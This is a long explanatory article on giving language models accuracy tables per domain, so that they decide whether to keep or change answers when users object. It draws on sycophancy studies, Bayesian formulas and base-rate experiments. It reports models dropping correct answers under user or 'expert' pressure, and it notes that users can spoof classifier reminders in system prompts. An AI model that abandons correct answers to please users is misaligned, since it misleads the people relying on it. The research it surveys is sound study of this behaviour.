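# Giving a language model reliability statistics at deployment time

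## What it means to give a language model its own accuracy figures

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text and writes a continuation of it. A reliability statistic is a figure, given to the model as text, for how often the model or another source has been right. The simplest case is a single sentence, such as "You answer 94% of European history questions correctly." Users often object to a model's answers, sometimes rightly. The hope is that a model given these figures will keep its answer on subjects where it is usually right and give way on subjects where it is usually wrong.

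### The context and who writes it

A language model can draw only on its weights, which hold what it learned in training, and its context, which is everything it reads before it writes a reply. OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. A model therefore has no information about how it did on last month's questions unless someone puts the results into its context.

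Several parties write that text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives each message a role. OpenAI writes the system messages, the developer who builds an application on the model writes the developer messages, and the user writes the user messages. Assistant messages normally hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs such as a web search. Other companies use "system prompt" for any standing text at the top of a conversation. OpenAI revised the document in August and October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

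The 2025 text also ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and tool output has no authority by default. This ranking settles whether an order such as "Hold your answer on history questions" beats a contrary order from the user. But a reliability statistic such as "You are right on 94% of history questions" is a claim of fact rather than an instruction, and a developer can be wrong about it.

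A statistic could come in through any of these channels. The developer could write it into the standing instructions, or a tool could return it on request. A router, which sorts incoming questions, could attach it to each question as router metadata, such as a domain label or an expected success rate. Something similar already happens for safety purposes. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt Anthropic published for one of its models, tells the model that Anthropic may send it reminders when a classifier fires, and that at least one kind arrives at the end of the user's message. It also warns that users can type text there that falsely claims to come from Anthropic.

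### An example, and the decision it should guide

Suppose a company runs a general reference assistant and has checked some of its past answers against a key. Its instructions to the model might include an accuracy table, which lists domains with the share of past questions in each that the model answered correctly. These figures are invented:

| Domain | Questions checked | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
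| European history | 400 | 94% |
| Drug interactions | 250 | 81% |
| Local tax rules | 120 | 38% |

A user asks when property-tax returns are due in a certain town. The domain classifier, the program that decides which row applies, attaches the line "domain: local tax rules; expected success rate: 38%". The model answers 30 April. The user replies that the date is 15 May and gives no source.

The model can now hold (keep 30 April), yield (adopt 15 May), or abstain, saying that it cannot settle the date but the town's tax office can. The 38% is a reason not to hold, but it is not enough to justify yielding, because there are many possible dates and the user may be guessing too. To decide whether to yield, the model also needs some idea of how often objecting users are right, which it can combine with the 38% using a formula from probability theory. If the same user had insisted that the Peace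 of Westphalia dates from 1658 rather than 1648, the 94% in the history row would have been grounds for holding, at least until the user offered a reason.

Each row of the table gives a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group before anyone considers the particular case. The details of the case should then change the estimate. For example, if the user pastes in the town's official notice, the 38% hardly matters.

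Calibration and discrimination are two other measures of how good a model's confidence is. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination. An accuracy table has the same weakness within each row. It can justify more confidence in the model's answers about history than in its answers about tax, but it gives every tax question the same 38%.

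A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones loses correct answers when it is allowed to abstain. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the option to abstain on trivia questions. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice in a row, but also on 62% of the questions it had got right both times.

Sycophancy is giving a user's claim more weight than the evidence for it warrants, so changing an answer is not always sycophantic. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that the usual measure, the share of answers a model changes under pushback, does not distinguish correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer. An accuracy table is supposed to help a model correct more mistakes and abandon fewer correct answers, so a lower rate of changed answers would not show that the table had worked.

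### Why anyone would supply the figures

Models misjudge their own ability, usually by overrating it. They also describe their own behaviour unreliably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say about themselves with what they do, including how often they would drop a correct answer when a user disagrees. When the questions described the particular items, the pooled answers of other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did. If asking a model about itself doesn't work, the obvious alternative is to measure it from outside.

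It seems sensible to measure reliability separately for each domain. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know and when they should decline to answer, Qwen3.5 scored 0.72 on commonsense questions and 0.25 on medicine. The score combines correct answers with proper abstention, so it is not plain accuracy. On the same benchmark, the score of an older model, Llama-3-8B, ranged from 0.28 to 0.44 depending on the wording around the question.

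The other reason to give a model its accuracy figures is that models sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) had models answer questions in medicine, science and law, then answer again after seeing a disagreement attributed to an expert. In 7,871 trials on items rated high-confidence in the benchmark, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 82.5%. The models changed their answers 1,267 times, including 904 times from right to wrong.

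The models were much more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. They reversed about 44% of their wrong answers and about 13% of their right ones. They still lost accuracy because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than eight to one at the start.

### How far yielding already follows competence

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They tested ten configurations on the same 200 items and collected 103,939 replies, each graded by two other models. Eight configurations were models without step-by-step reasoning, and the other two were models from that group with reasoning at its maximum. The model first answered a question on its own, and a scripted user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. Where a question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong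 one. There were 13 pressure conditions. One was plain repetition, eight added a fallacy such as an appeal to authority, and four added an emotional framing.

The main measure was how often the model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer, leaving out conversations in which it had endorsed that answer from the start. For the eight models without reasoning:

| Kind of question | Example of what the user pushed | Conceded |
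|---|---|---|
| Anchored fact, one lookup to check | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzle, one clue refutes the claim | The Swede's colour is red | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed | The Dane's pet is a dog | 29.7% |
| Quantity nobody knows | A certain galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion should be legal in nearly all circumstances | 13.1% |
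| Personal choice | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% |

The kind of question explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the style of pressure explained almost none of it. Plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals. Of the models' final concessions, 84% first appeared after the first push.

The most relevant result for accuracy tables is that models conceded far more often on deep puzzles they could not solve than on those they could. Yang and colleagues classified each puzzle using the model's first answers to it in the other twelve conditions, before any pressure. They called a puzzle solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were. Models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable puzzles (3.5%) and in 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5%). With maximum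 reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 70% of the deep puzzles to solving all of them, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24% to 98%, and neither model conceded on any of them.

So yielding already partly tracks competence without a table, which limits what a table can add. A perfect instruction to hold wherever the model is reliable would have prevented only 11 of the 125 deep-puzzle concessions in those two groups. In the other 114, the model mostly had no correct answer to defend, so holding would have been little better than yielding, and it should have abstained or thought longer. A table would also have trouble separating shallow questions from deep ones. Each shallow question shares its puzzle and clues with a deep one, so a domain classifier would very likely label both "logic puzzles" and give them the same figure, even though the models' own behaviour roughly distinguished them.

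Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern with moral vignettes, which have no answer key. Across ten models, a user's mildly worded contrary opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more on vignettes where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. The relationship is loose, though, since Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts still moved by 17.5 points on vignettes it had judged the same way all 21 times.

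There is room for a table in at least two places. One is a domain where a model's readiness to yield is out of line with its accuracy. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, the five models in the main test began with nearly the same accuracy in medicine (87%), science (86%) and law (86%), yet they reversed 23% of their answers in medicine, 9% in science and 19% in law. Figures showing three nearly equal rows would at least have given them no reason to be so much more pliable about medicine. (Four other models, on a smaller pool of questions, reversed between 5% and 9% in every domain.)

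Longer reasoning can solve a puzzle, but it cannot recover an obscure fact, such as a tax deadline, that the model never properly learned. The common facts in Yang and colleagues' study were ones like the boiling point of water, so their 1.3% figure is weak evidence about half-remembered facts. Their user was also always wrong on questions with an answer key, so the study could not show whether models yield when the user is right. Tran's experiments suggest that small models follow whatever answer the user supplies. Of 81 trivia errors that persisted when the question was repeated, stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, while asking again fixed almost none. Stating a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into errors.

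### Three ways to use a track record

Showing the figures to the model is only one option. It takes little work, and the operator can correct a wrong number by editing a line of text. It also lets the model weigh a figure against the details of a request, such as a pasted notice from the tax office. This works only if the model picks the figure that applies and gives it the right weight.

An operator can instead have a separate program apply the accuracy record. After the model answers, the program looks up the model's accuracy in that domain. If the figure is under 50%, the program sends the question to a person. If it is over 90%, the program keeps the original answer when a user objects without giving a reason. The model never receives the figure, so it cannot misread it. But a simple rule like this uses only a domain label and a percentage, so it cannot evaluate the argument when a user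 does give a reason.

The developer can instead train the record into the model, adjusting its weights until it keeps or changes its answers in better proportion to its accuracy. In related work, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains Qwen3 models with a reward on three-turn exchanges, then measures how they respond to disagreement on 327 held-out questions. Training can adjust the model's behaviour for individual questions, which a table of accuracy by domain cannot do. But nobody can edit a figure inside the weights, and the record describes the model before training changed it.

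### What laboratories put in the context

No laboratory appears to document putting accuracy figures for each domain in a deployed model's context. The best evidence comes from the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps. Neither the Claude Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 nor the June prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains such figures.

Both prompts contain a cruder kind of reliability information, a date "past which it can't answer reliably". The date is the end of May 2026 for Opus 5, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same sentence with a June 2026 date in the prompt for Fable 5.1. The date divides questions into two groups by reliability but gives no accuracy figure for either. When a user asserts something about events after the date and the model cannot search,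 the prompts tell it to neither confirm nor deny the claim, which amounts to abstaining. The Opus 5 prompt also mentions a router, saying that safeguards on a stronger model may have redirected some questions to Opus 5 and that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure measures how often the router acts, not how often the answers are right.

The published prompts are only part of the context. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic releases one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and uses unreleased versions in other chats. Willison concluded from Fable 5.1's description of its own context that important portions remain unpublished. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that the August revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but mentions no accuracy figures. Practices at Google, xAI and Microsoft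 may differ, and any developer can put a table of accuracy figures in its own application without disclosing it.

No published study appears to have given a model a table of its own accuracy by domain and then measured whether it keeps or changes its answer when a user objects. The arguments for and against such tables therefore rely mostly on related experiments.

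## What correct use of a reliability figure would look like

In simple cases, Bayes' theorem provides a standard for judging whether a model uses its accuracy figures properly. The theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives.

### Weighing the model's record against the user's

Take a yes-or-no question on which the model and the user disagree. Call the model's chance of being right *a* and the user's chance *u*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Either the model is right and the user wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *u*), or the user is right and the model wrong, which has probability *u*(1 − *a*). Bayes' theorem here amounts to throwing out the cases in which they would have agreed and comparing the two that remain. The odds of the model's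 answer against the user's are

*a*(1 − *u*) to *u*(1 − *a*).

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and they disagree. Multiplying the chance that one is right by the chance that the other is wrong gives 0.27 for the model and 0.07 for the user. The model's answer therefore has a 0.27/0.34, or 79%, chance of being right, and the model should keep it. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so its answer has a 39% chance of being right and it should defer to the user. When there are two options and either mistake would be equally bad, the model should side with whoever is right more often.

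Most questions have more than two possible answers, so both parties can be wrong. Suppose there are four options and each party's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. In the first case, the model's answer then has a 75% chance of being correct, the user's has 19%, and the other two options share 6%. The odds between the model's answer and the user's are still 27 to 7, but each is slightly less likely to be correct than it was with only two options.

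That loss is much larger for the property-tax question, where the model had been right 38% of the time and there were many possible dates. Suppose that users who name a date are right 30% of the time. When the two dates differ, the model's has about a 30% chance of being right and the user's about 21%. There is about a 49% chance that both are wrong, so the model should refer the user to the tax office.

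Errors rarely spread evenly, though. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and the user 70%, and they disagree on a four-option question. If 90% of users' mistakes on that question are the same misconception, and the user is asserting it, the odds in the model's favour rise from about 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The model can't tell which wrong answers are popular from a single percentage for the whole domain.

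The same calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because multiplication becomes addition. An accuracy of 90% is 2.20 on this scale, and 70% is 0.85. Subtracting the user's log-odds from the model's gives 1.35, which converts back to 79%. For a model at 60%, the result is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, or 39%. Each additional independent user who objects is another subtraction. On a yes-or-no question, a second such user at 70% lowers the 90% model's probability of being right to 62%, and a third lowers it to 41%, so the model should then yield.

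*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) shows that a group has its best chance of choosing correctly between two options that are equally likely at the outset if it weights each member's vote by the log-odds that the member is right, provided members judge independently. In the paper's example, five members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best members alone, while a suitably weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Each member's weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, so a row in an accuracy table would carry the same weight no matter who disagreed. If one option is more likely from the start, the weights stay the same, but the other option needs a higher total to be chosen.

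Independence is the weakest assumption here. If *c* is the chance that the model and user are both right, then when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the model is right are (*a* − *c*) to (*u* − *c*). With accuracies of 90% for the model and 70% for the user, independence means that *c* is 63%. If both tend to get the same hard questions wrong, *c* might be 66%, and the odds rise to 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that the model is right. If the user is right only where the model is also right, every objection is mistaken. At the other extreme, the user knows the answer to every question the model gets wrong. The model still has a 75% chance of being right when they disagree, because the user also makes many mistakes where the model is right.

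Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' theorem in a similar way to separate sycophancy from proper yielding.

### Accuracy on challenged answers

The formula above assumes that the user has an answer to every question. Real users object to only a few replies, and they don't choose those at random, so the domain's accuracy is often the wrong number to start from.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in a domain and 900 are right. Users object to 5% of the right answers (45) and 60% of the wrong ones (60), so only 45 of the 105 challenged answers, or 43%, are right. A model that relied on the 90% figure in its table and defended every challenged answer would be wrong in most of those cases. Multiplying the table's odds of 9 to 1 by the ratio of the objection rates, 5 to 60, gives the odds that a challenged answer is right, 3 to 4.

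The 43% already accounts for the user's reliability, because the two objection rates measure how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. Applying the user's accuracy again would be an error. For example, multiplying the 3 to 4 odds by 3 to 7 because users are right 70% of the time would give 24%.

The remaining 57% is not the chance that the user is right either, because a user can correctly sense that a date is wrong and propose another wrong date. To choose between keeping its answer, accepting the user's and abstaining, the model needs figures for how often its own answer was right among the challenged ones, how often the user's was, and how often neither was.

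Accuracy on challenged answers can differ greatly from overall accuracy, as an experiment with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, shows. Samani and Atkeson (2026) use the experiment as a running example in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, their review of how systems can adjust their reliance on language models. Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 55 of them valid. It rejected 7 of the 45 invalid plans and 1 of the 55 valid ones, so only one in eight of the plans it rejected was valid, compared with 55% of all the plans. Its few objections were nearly always justified, but its approval meant little, since 38 of the 92 plans it accepted were invalid.

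Human users seem much less discriminating than that. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined replies in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back after a correct challenge and 23.8% after an incorrect one. The rates were 7.2% after a correct endorsement and 12.2% after an incorrect one. The next table shows accuracy on challenged answers at four levels of domain accuracy, using these rates and the invented ones above.

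| Accuracy in the domain | Invented rates (5% of right answers, 60% of wrong) | Huang, after endorsements (7.2%, 12.2%) | Huang, after challenges (19.3%, 23.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 57% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 43% | 84% | 88% |
| 81% | 26% | 72% | 78% |
| 38% | 5% | 27% | 33% |

An objection should nearly always reduce the model's confidence noticeably under the invented rates, but should hardly change it under the measured ones. The measured rates are rough because the split by correctness was exploratory and leaves out users who walked away, and because the conversations concern positions that users held, which may differ from quick factual questions. Errors in judging correctness also make right and wrong answers look more alike, so objections may be more informative than these figures suggest. When a second model relabelled some of the challenges, the rates came out at 14% and 27%,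 which would put the 90% row at 82%. An operator has to measure these rates on its own users because it can't guess them.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for that measurement. When Huang had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, play the user in the same conversations, it pushed back against 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones, and against 16.2% of correct endorsements and 58.1% of incorrect ones. In a domain with 90% accuracy, those rates would mean that 80% of the disputed challenges and 72% of the disputed endorsements were correct, compared with 88% and 84% with real users. A model that relied on the simulated figures would yield too readily. The size of this error depends on which model plays the user, since other simulators behaved differently.

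In philosophy, Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) reaches the same conclusion about which number matters. It asks how far to trust yourself when an adviser disagrees with you. Elga argues that your confidence should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and you disagree on a hot day, you should rely on the friend's record on hot days rather than their overall ability. In another case, two people work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The person who got $28 can stay confident, because answers that look absurd have usually been wrong.

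For a model, the circumstances might be that the user cites a source, or has already been right twice in the conversation. Suppose that in the domain where the model is right 90% of the time, users object with a source to 1% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After a sourced objection, the odds that the model's answer is right are 9 to 30, or a probability of 23%, compared with 43% after objections in general. The model should use the 23% in place of the 43% and not multiply the two. Elga adds that the circumstances must not include the detailed reasoning about the disputed question, because the earlier estimate would then no longer be independent of the dispute.

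He also gives a reason to be careful about who fills in the table. Suppose two people judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If each may assume, whenever they disagree, that the other is probably mistaken, each will become sure of having the better record, with no evidence for it. An operator who let the model decide which of its challenged answers had been right would build the model's record in much the same way.

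### Counting the same evidence twice

A model's confidence in an answer and its reliability figure for that subject both largely reflect its knowledge of the subject, which should count only once. Suppose the model is 90% confident in an answer about history and then reads that it gets 90% of history questions right. If it treated the figure as independent evidence, it would multiply odds of 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and get 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence. On a yes-or-no question, it would then accept a user's opposing answer only if the user was right more than 98.8% of the time.

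The correct procedure is to start from the 90% accuracy in the history row and adjust it for how confident the model is on this question. Say the record shows that the model sounds certain on 80% of the history answers it gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Sounding certain then doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, which is about a 95% chance. If the model sounded certain equally often in both cases, its confidence would add no information and the estimate would stay at 90%. An operator could do this calculation in advance and give each domain separate figures for confident and hesitant answers.

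*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines how well models avoid double counting. It uses 2,976 small puzzles, each about a hidden state that was either 0 or 1. Two sources sent three reports each, and any single report was right 65% of the time. The puzzles varied in how far the three reports from one source repeated the same error. Three agreeing reports from one source counted as three if they were independent, as one if they merely restated a single reading, and as 1.7 or 1.3 in the intermediate cases. The prompt gave all the numbers needed to calculate an exact answer.

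Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave that answer, to within a tenth of a percentage point, in 2,974 and 2,975 of the puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did so in 1,114. GPT-6 Luna most often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. When three reports together carried only as much evidence as one, Haiku weighed them as 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 65% after a single report that is right 65% of the time. Counting that report 2.9 times would move them to 86%, and counting it 5.5 times would move them to 97%.

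To stop models from counting a source more than once, Shao and colleagues told them to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were restatements, Haiku's average squared error fell from 0.031 to 0.001, roughly equivalent to being off by 3 percentage points every time instead of 18. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Haiku discard good evidence, and its error rose from 0.014 to 0.043. Opus and Sol had been almost perfect without the instruction, but they followed it faithfully, so their error with independent reports rose from nearly zero to 0.044. A vaguer note telling models to avoid both over-counting and under-counting did almost no harm, but it helped Haiku much less with the restated reports.

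Two follow-up runs are relevant to accuracy tables, although each changed the date of the run along with the prompt. In one, the researchers replaced the exact degree of overlap with a verbal description. Opus and Sol had each matched the exact answer in all 998 puzzles of that subset, but now matched it in 319 and 435 respectively. Their weighting stayed sensible, but they no longer had the information to be exact. This is closer to the position of a model reading its own record, because no table includes a figure for how far it overlaps with the confidence the model already has. In the other run, the prompt told models not to show their reasoning, and Haiku's exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. A small model that must reply at once is therefore likely to combine figures badly.

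Telling a model plainly that reports share a source does not always stop it from counting them as separate evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models judged claims about invented people and accepted far more lies when three outlets carried the same report than when one did, even with a note that all the copies were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model from 2025, took the note into account. Neither study tested a model's own confidence alongside a table of its record, so how often models would count those two as separate evidence remains unmeasured.

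### What each mistake costs

When a user disputes a model's answer, whether the model should keep it depends on the model's chance of being right and on how bad each possible mistake would be. The model can keep a wrong answer when the user is right, or give up a right answer when the user is wrong. Let *H* be the harm from the first mistake and *Y* the harm from the second. If exactly one of the two parties is right, the model should keep its answer when its chance of being right exceeds *H*/(*H* + *Y*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

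Suppose the model says two drugs are unsafe together and the user insists that they are safe. If the model wrongly yields, someone may be harmed, while if it wrongly holds, the user loses some time checking with a pharmacist. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the threshold for holding drops to 10%, and the model should hold even in the earlier case where its answer had only a 39% chance of being right. If the model instead says the combination is safe and the user says it is dangerous, wrongly holding becomes the worse mistake by the same ratio, and the threshold rises to 90%. A 79% chance of being right is then too low for the model to hold, although the same figure would be enough in the first conversation.

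The option to abstain adds another threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the usual scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. Under this rule, the model should answer when the answer's chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the threshold is 80%, so a model that gives its own answer a 79% chance of being right and the user's answer 21% should give neither. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fixes the threshold first and derives the points from it. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. Both formulas need a good estimate of the chance of being right, and an overconfident model can follow them exactly and still answer too often. The reliability figure should improve that estimate, but the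 operator has to decide how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one.

Models don't follow stated thresholds closely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models declined more often as the stated penalty or threshold rose, but still departed from the best policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 47% of items when the instructed threshold was only 10%. In one of these experiments, models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps. An explicit instruction to abstain affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did. An operator who wants a particular threshold would do better to test the model's behaviour than to assume it follows the number in the prompt.

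### What a table has to state

"History: 94%" is not enough for any of these calculations. Samani and Atkeson argue that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference and inputs it is based on. In the block-rearranging experiment, GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a separate program checked the plans and sent the faulty ones back for revision, 88 were valid. A table could list either number as the model's planning accuracy, but only the 40% describes GPT-4 working alone.

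A usable row would need to state:

- what counted as right, and who or what decided. If another language model did the scoring, the two may share errors, and the figure will be too high.
- which answer the figure describes. It should be the first one, before any user or program had corrected it.
- which questions went into it and how the operator chose them. A record built only from complaints describes challenged answers, and a record built from an exam may describe neither those nor ordinary use.
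- how many questions there were, when they were asked, and which version of the model answered them.
- how many answers users challenged, and how often the model, the user or neither turned out to be right.

The last item is the hardest to collect, because an operator learns the outcome only for answers that somebody checks. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample even after a system seems reliable, since otherwise nobody would notice if it got worse.

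With invented numbers, the history row might then read: "Of 400 questions drawn at random from September's traffic, the model's first answer was right on 376, scored against a reference work. Users challenged 33 answers. The model was right in 19 of these cases, the user in 11 and neither in 3." After an objection, then, the model's answer has a 58% chance of being right and the user's has 33%. If wrongly keeping an answer is as bad as wrongly giving it up, the model should still keep its answer, but with much less confidence than its overall accuracy of 94% would justify. The 58% is also a rough estimate, since it is based on only 33 cases.

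## Tests of base-rate reasoning in language models

When a user objects to an answer, a model with an accuracy table has to combine the table's base rate for the whole domain with the objection, which is evidence about one answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people combine base rates with evidence about single cases, and several research groups have now given similar problems to language models.

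### A worked problem

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, which means a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A positive result is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so it raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 10:99.

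Someone who answers near 90% is showing base-rate neglect, because they have taken the test's detection rate as the chance of illness and ignored how rare the disease is. Someone who answers 1% has made the opposite mistake of ignoring the test result.

In 1973, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found base-rate neglect in people. Participants read short personality sketches and estimated how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had learned that 70 of the 100 people described were engineers, and others that only 30 were. The odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high for the first group, but the two groups gave nearly the same estimates.

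People solve base-rate problems better with natural frequencies, which are counts such as "9 of 10", than with percentages. A count such as 9 ill people among 98 positive tests already includes the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) describes an experiment in which schoolchildren aged roughly 9 to 12 could not solve such problems when given probabilities. When given counts, the oldest children did as well as adults who were given probabilities.

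### Problems that supply every number

Araya gave three models a puzzle about a girl who left a card in one of three books. One of the books is next to a cat, and the card is in that book 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is there and 10% of the time when it is elsewhere. The cat says the card is not next to it.

In 100 such cases, the card would be next to the cat in 90, and the cat would deny it in 18 of those. The card would be elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat would truthfully say so in 9. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat denies it, or 67%.

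The same calculation, with the user in place of the cat, gives a model's accuracy on challenged answers. A model that neglected the base rate would trust the user, as a careless solver trusts the cat, and could change an answer it should keep.

Araya ran the puzzle in February 2025 with four prompts, each adding a hint to the one before:

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.0 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
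| Percentages only | Right book once, wrong book once, faulty reasoning both times | Wrong book | Correct |
| Use natural frequencies | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Right book, wrong probability (50%) |
| Count 100 plastic blocks | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Correct |
| Colour the blocks and explain to a 12-year-old | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Correct |

When given only percentages, o3-mini reasoned that the cat was unlikely to be lying and believed it, which is base-rate neglect. Gemini made the same mistake in one run. In the other, it made the opposite mistake by relying mainly on the 90%, and chose the right book by luck.

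Araya's experiment is too small to show whether counts helped o3-mini. Araya ran each prompt only once or twice per model, and the later prompts combined several hints. The models also had to work out which book was nearest to the cat from coordinates in an imaginary photograph, which was another possible source of error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CogBias*, a benchmark of biases in language models, that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in models too, but elsewhere they describe the paper they cite for this as a study of syllogisms. Still, writing "376 of 400" next to "94%" takes an operator almost no effort, and it also shows how large the sample was.

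The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have little trouble with this kind of arithmetic, judging by their results on Shao and colleagues' double-counting puzzles. Much of the improvement appears to come from reasoning at length. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested a broad set of current models on a task that separates gathering evidence from combining it. Extended reasoning made models much better at combining evidence but only modestly better at gathering it. A model in a dispute may need both skills, since asking the user for a source is often more useful than calculating carefully without one.

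### Problems where the model estimates the numbers

An operator will rarely supply every number. The table may list 94% for history, but the model still has to judge how much a particular objection should count. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments, with more than 5,000 trials, that tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on problems where the model makes its own estimates.

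In one test, Vitali and Banaji told two language models that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that the man (or, in other trials, the woman) had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji put the model's first estimate and these shares into Bayes' theorem and compared the result with its second estimate. Each model did this 420 times, and both came close to the Bayesian answer, as 294 people had in an earlier study.

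This is weaker evidence of base-rate reasoning than it appears. In 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurses operate, whoever operated must be the doctor, whether the first estimate was 67% or 7%, so a model that ignored the base rate would give the same answer. The human participants tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery, so the base rate still mattered for them. A second version, about a pilot and a flight attendant, has the same weakness, because the models' own figures made the evidence conclusive in 99.0% of GPT-4o's trials and 95.6% of Claude's.

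The order of the questions changed the answers. When Claude first estimated the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, it then answered 100% in all 210 trials. When it made those estimates last, its median answer was 95%, even though its estimates still implied 100%. The order affected people's answers less. An operator might therefore get more consistent decisions by having the model write down how informative an objection is before it decides whether to yield.

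CogBias is newer but tests base-rate reasoning less directly. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 3,000 pairs of questions that differed in one detail. For example, a marketing manager estimates how likely a new line of cleaning products is to succeed, either with no further information or after hearing that a competitor's similar line did well. The added details changed the average estimate by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. About a fifth of the individual answers moved by more than 10 points.

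These averages pool 30 biases, including base-rate neglect, so they can't show how large base-rate neglect is on its own. Some of the movement may also be reasonable, because a competitor's success is real evidence. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, accuracy on these questions fell by 4.4 points. An operator's general reminder to weigh the evidence properly may therefore not make a model use its accuracy table any better.

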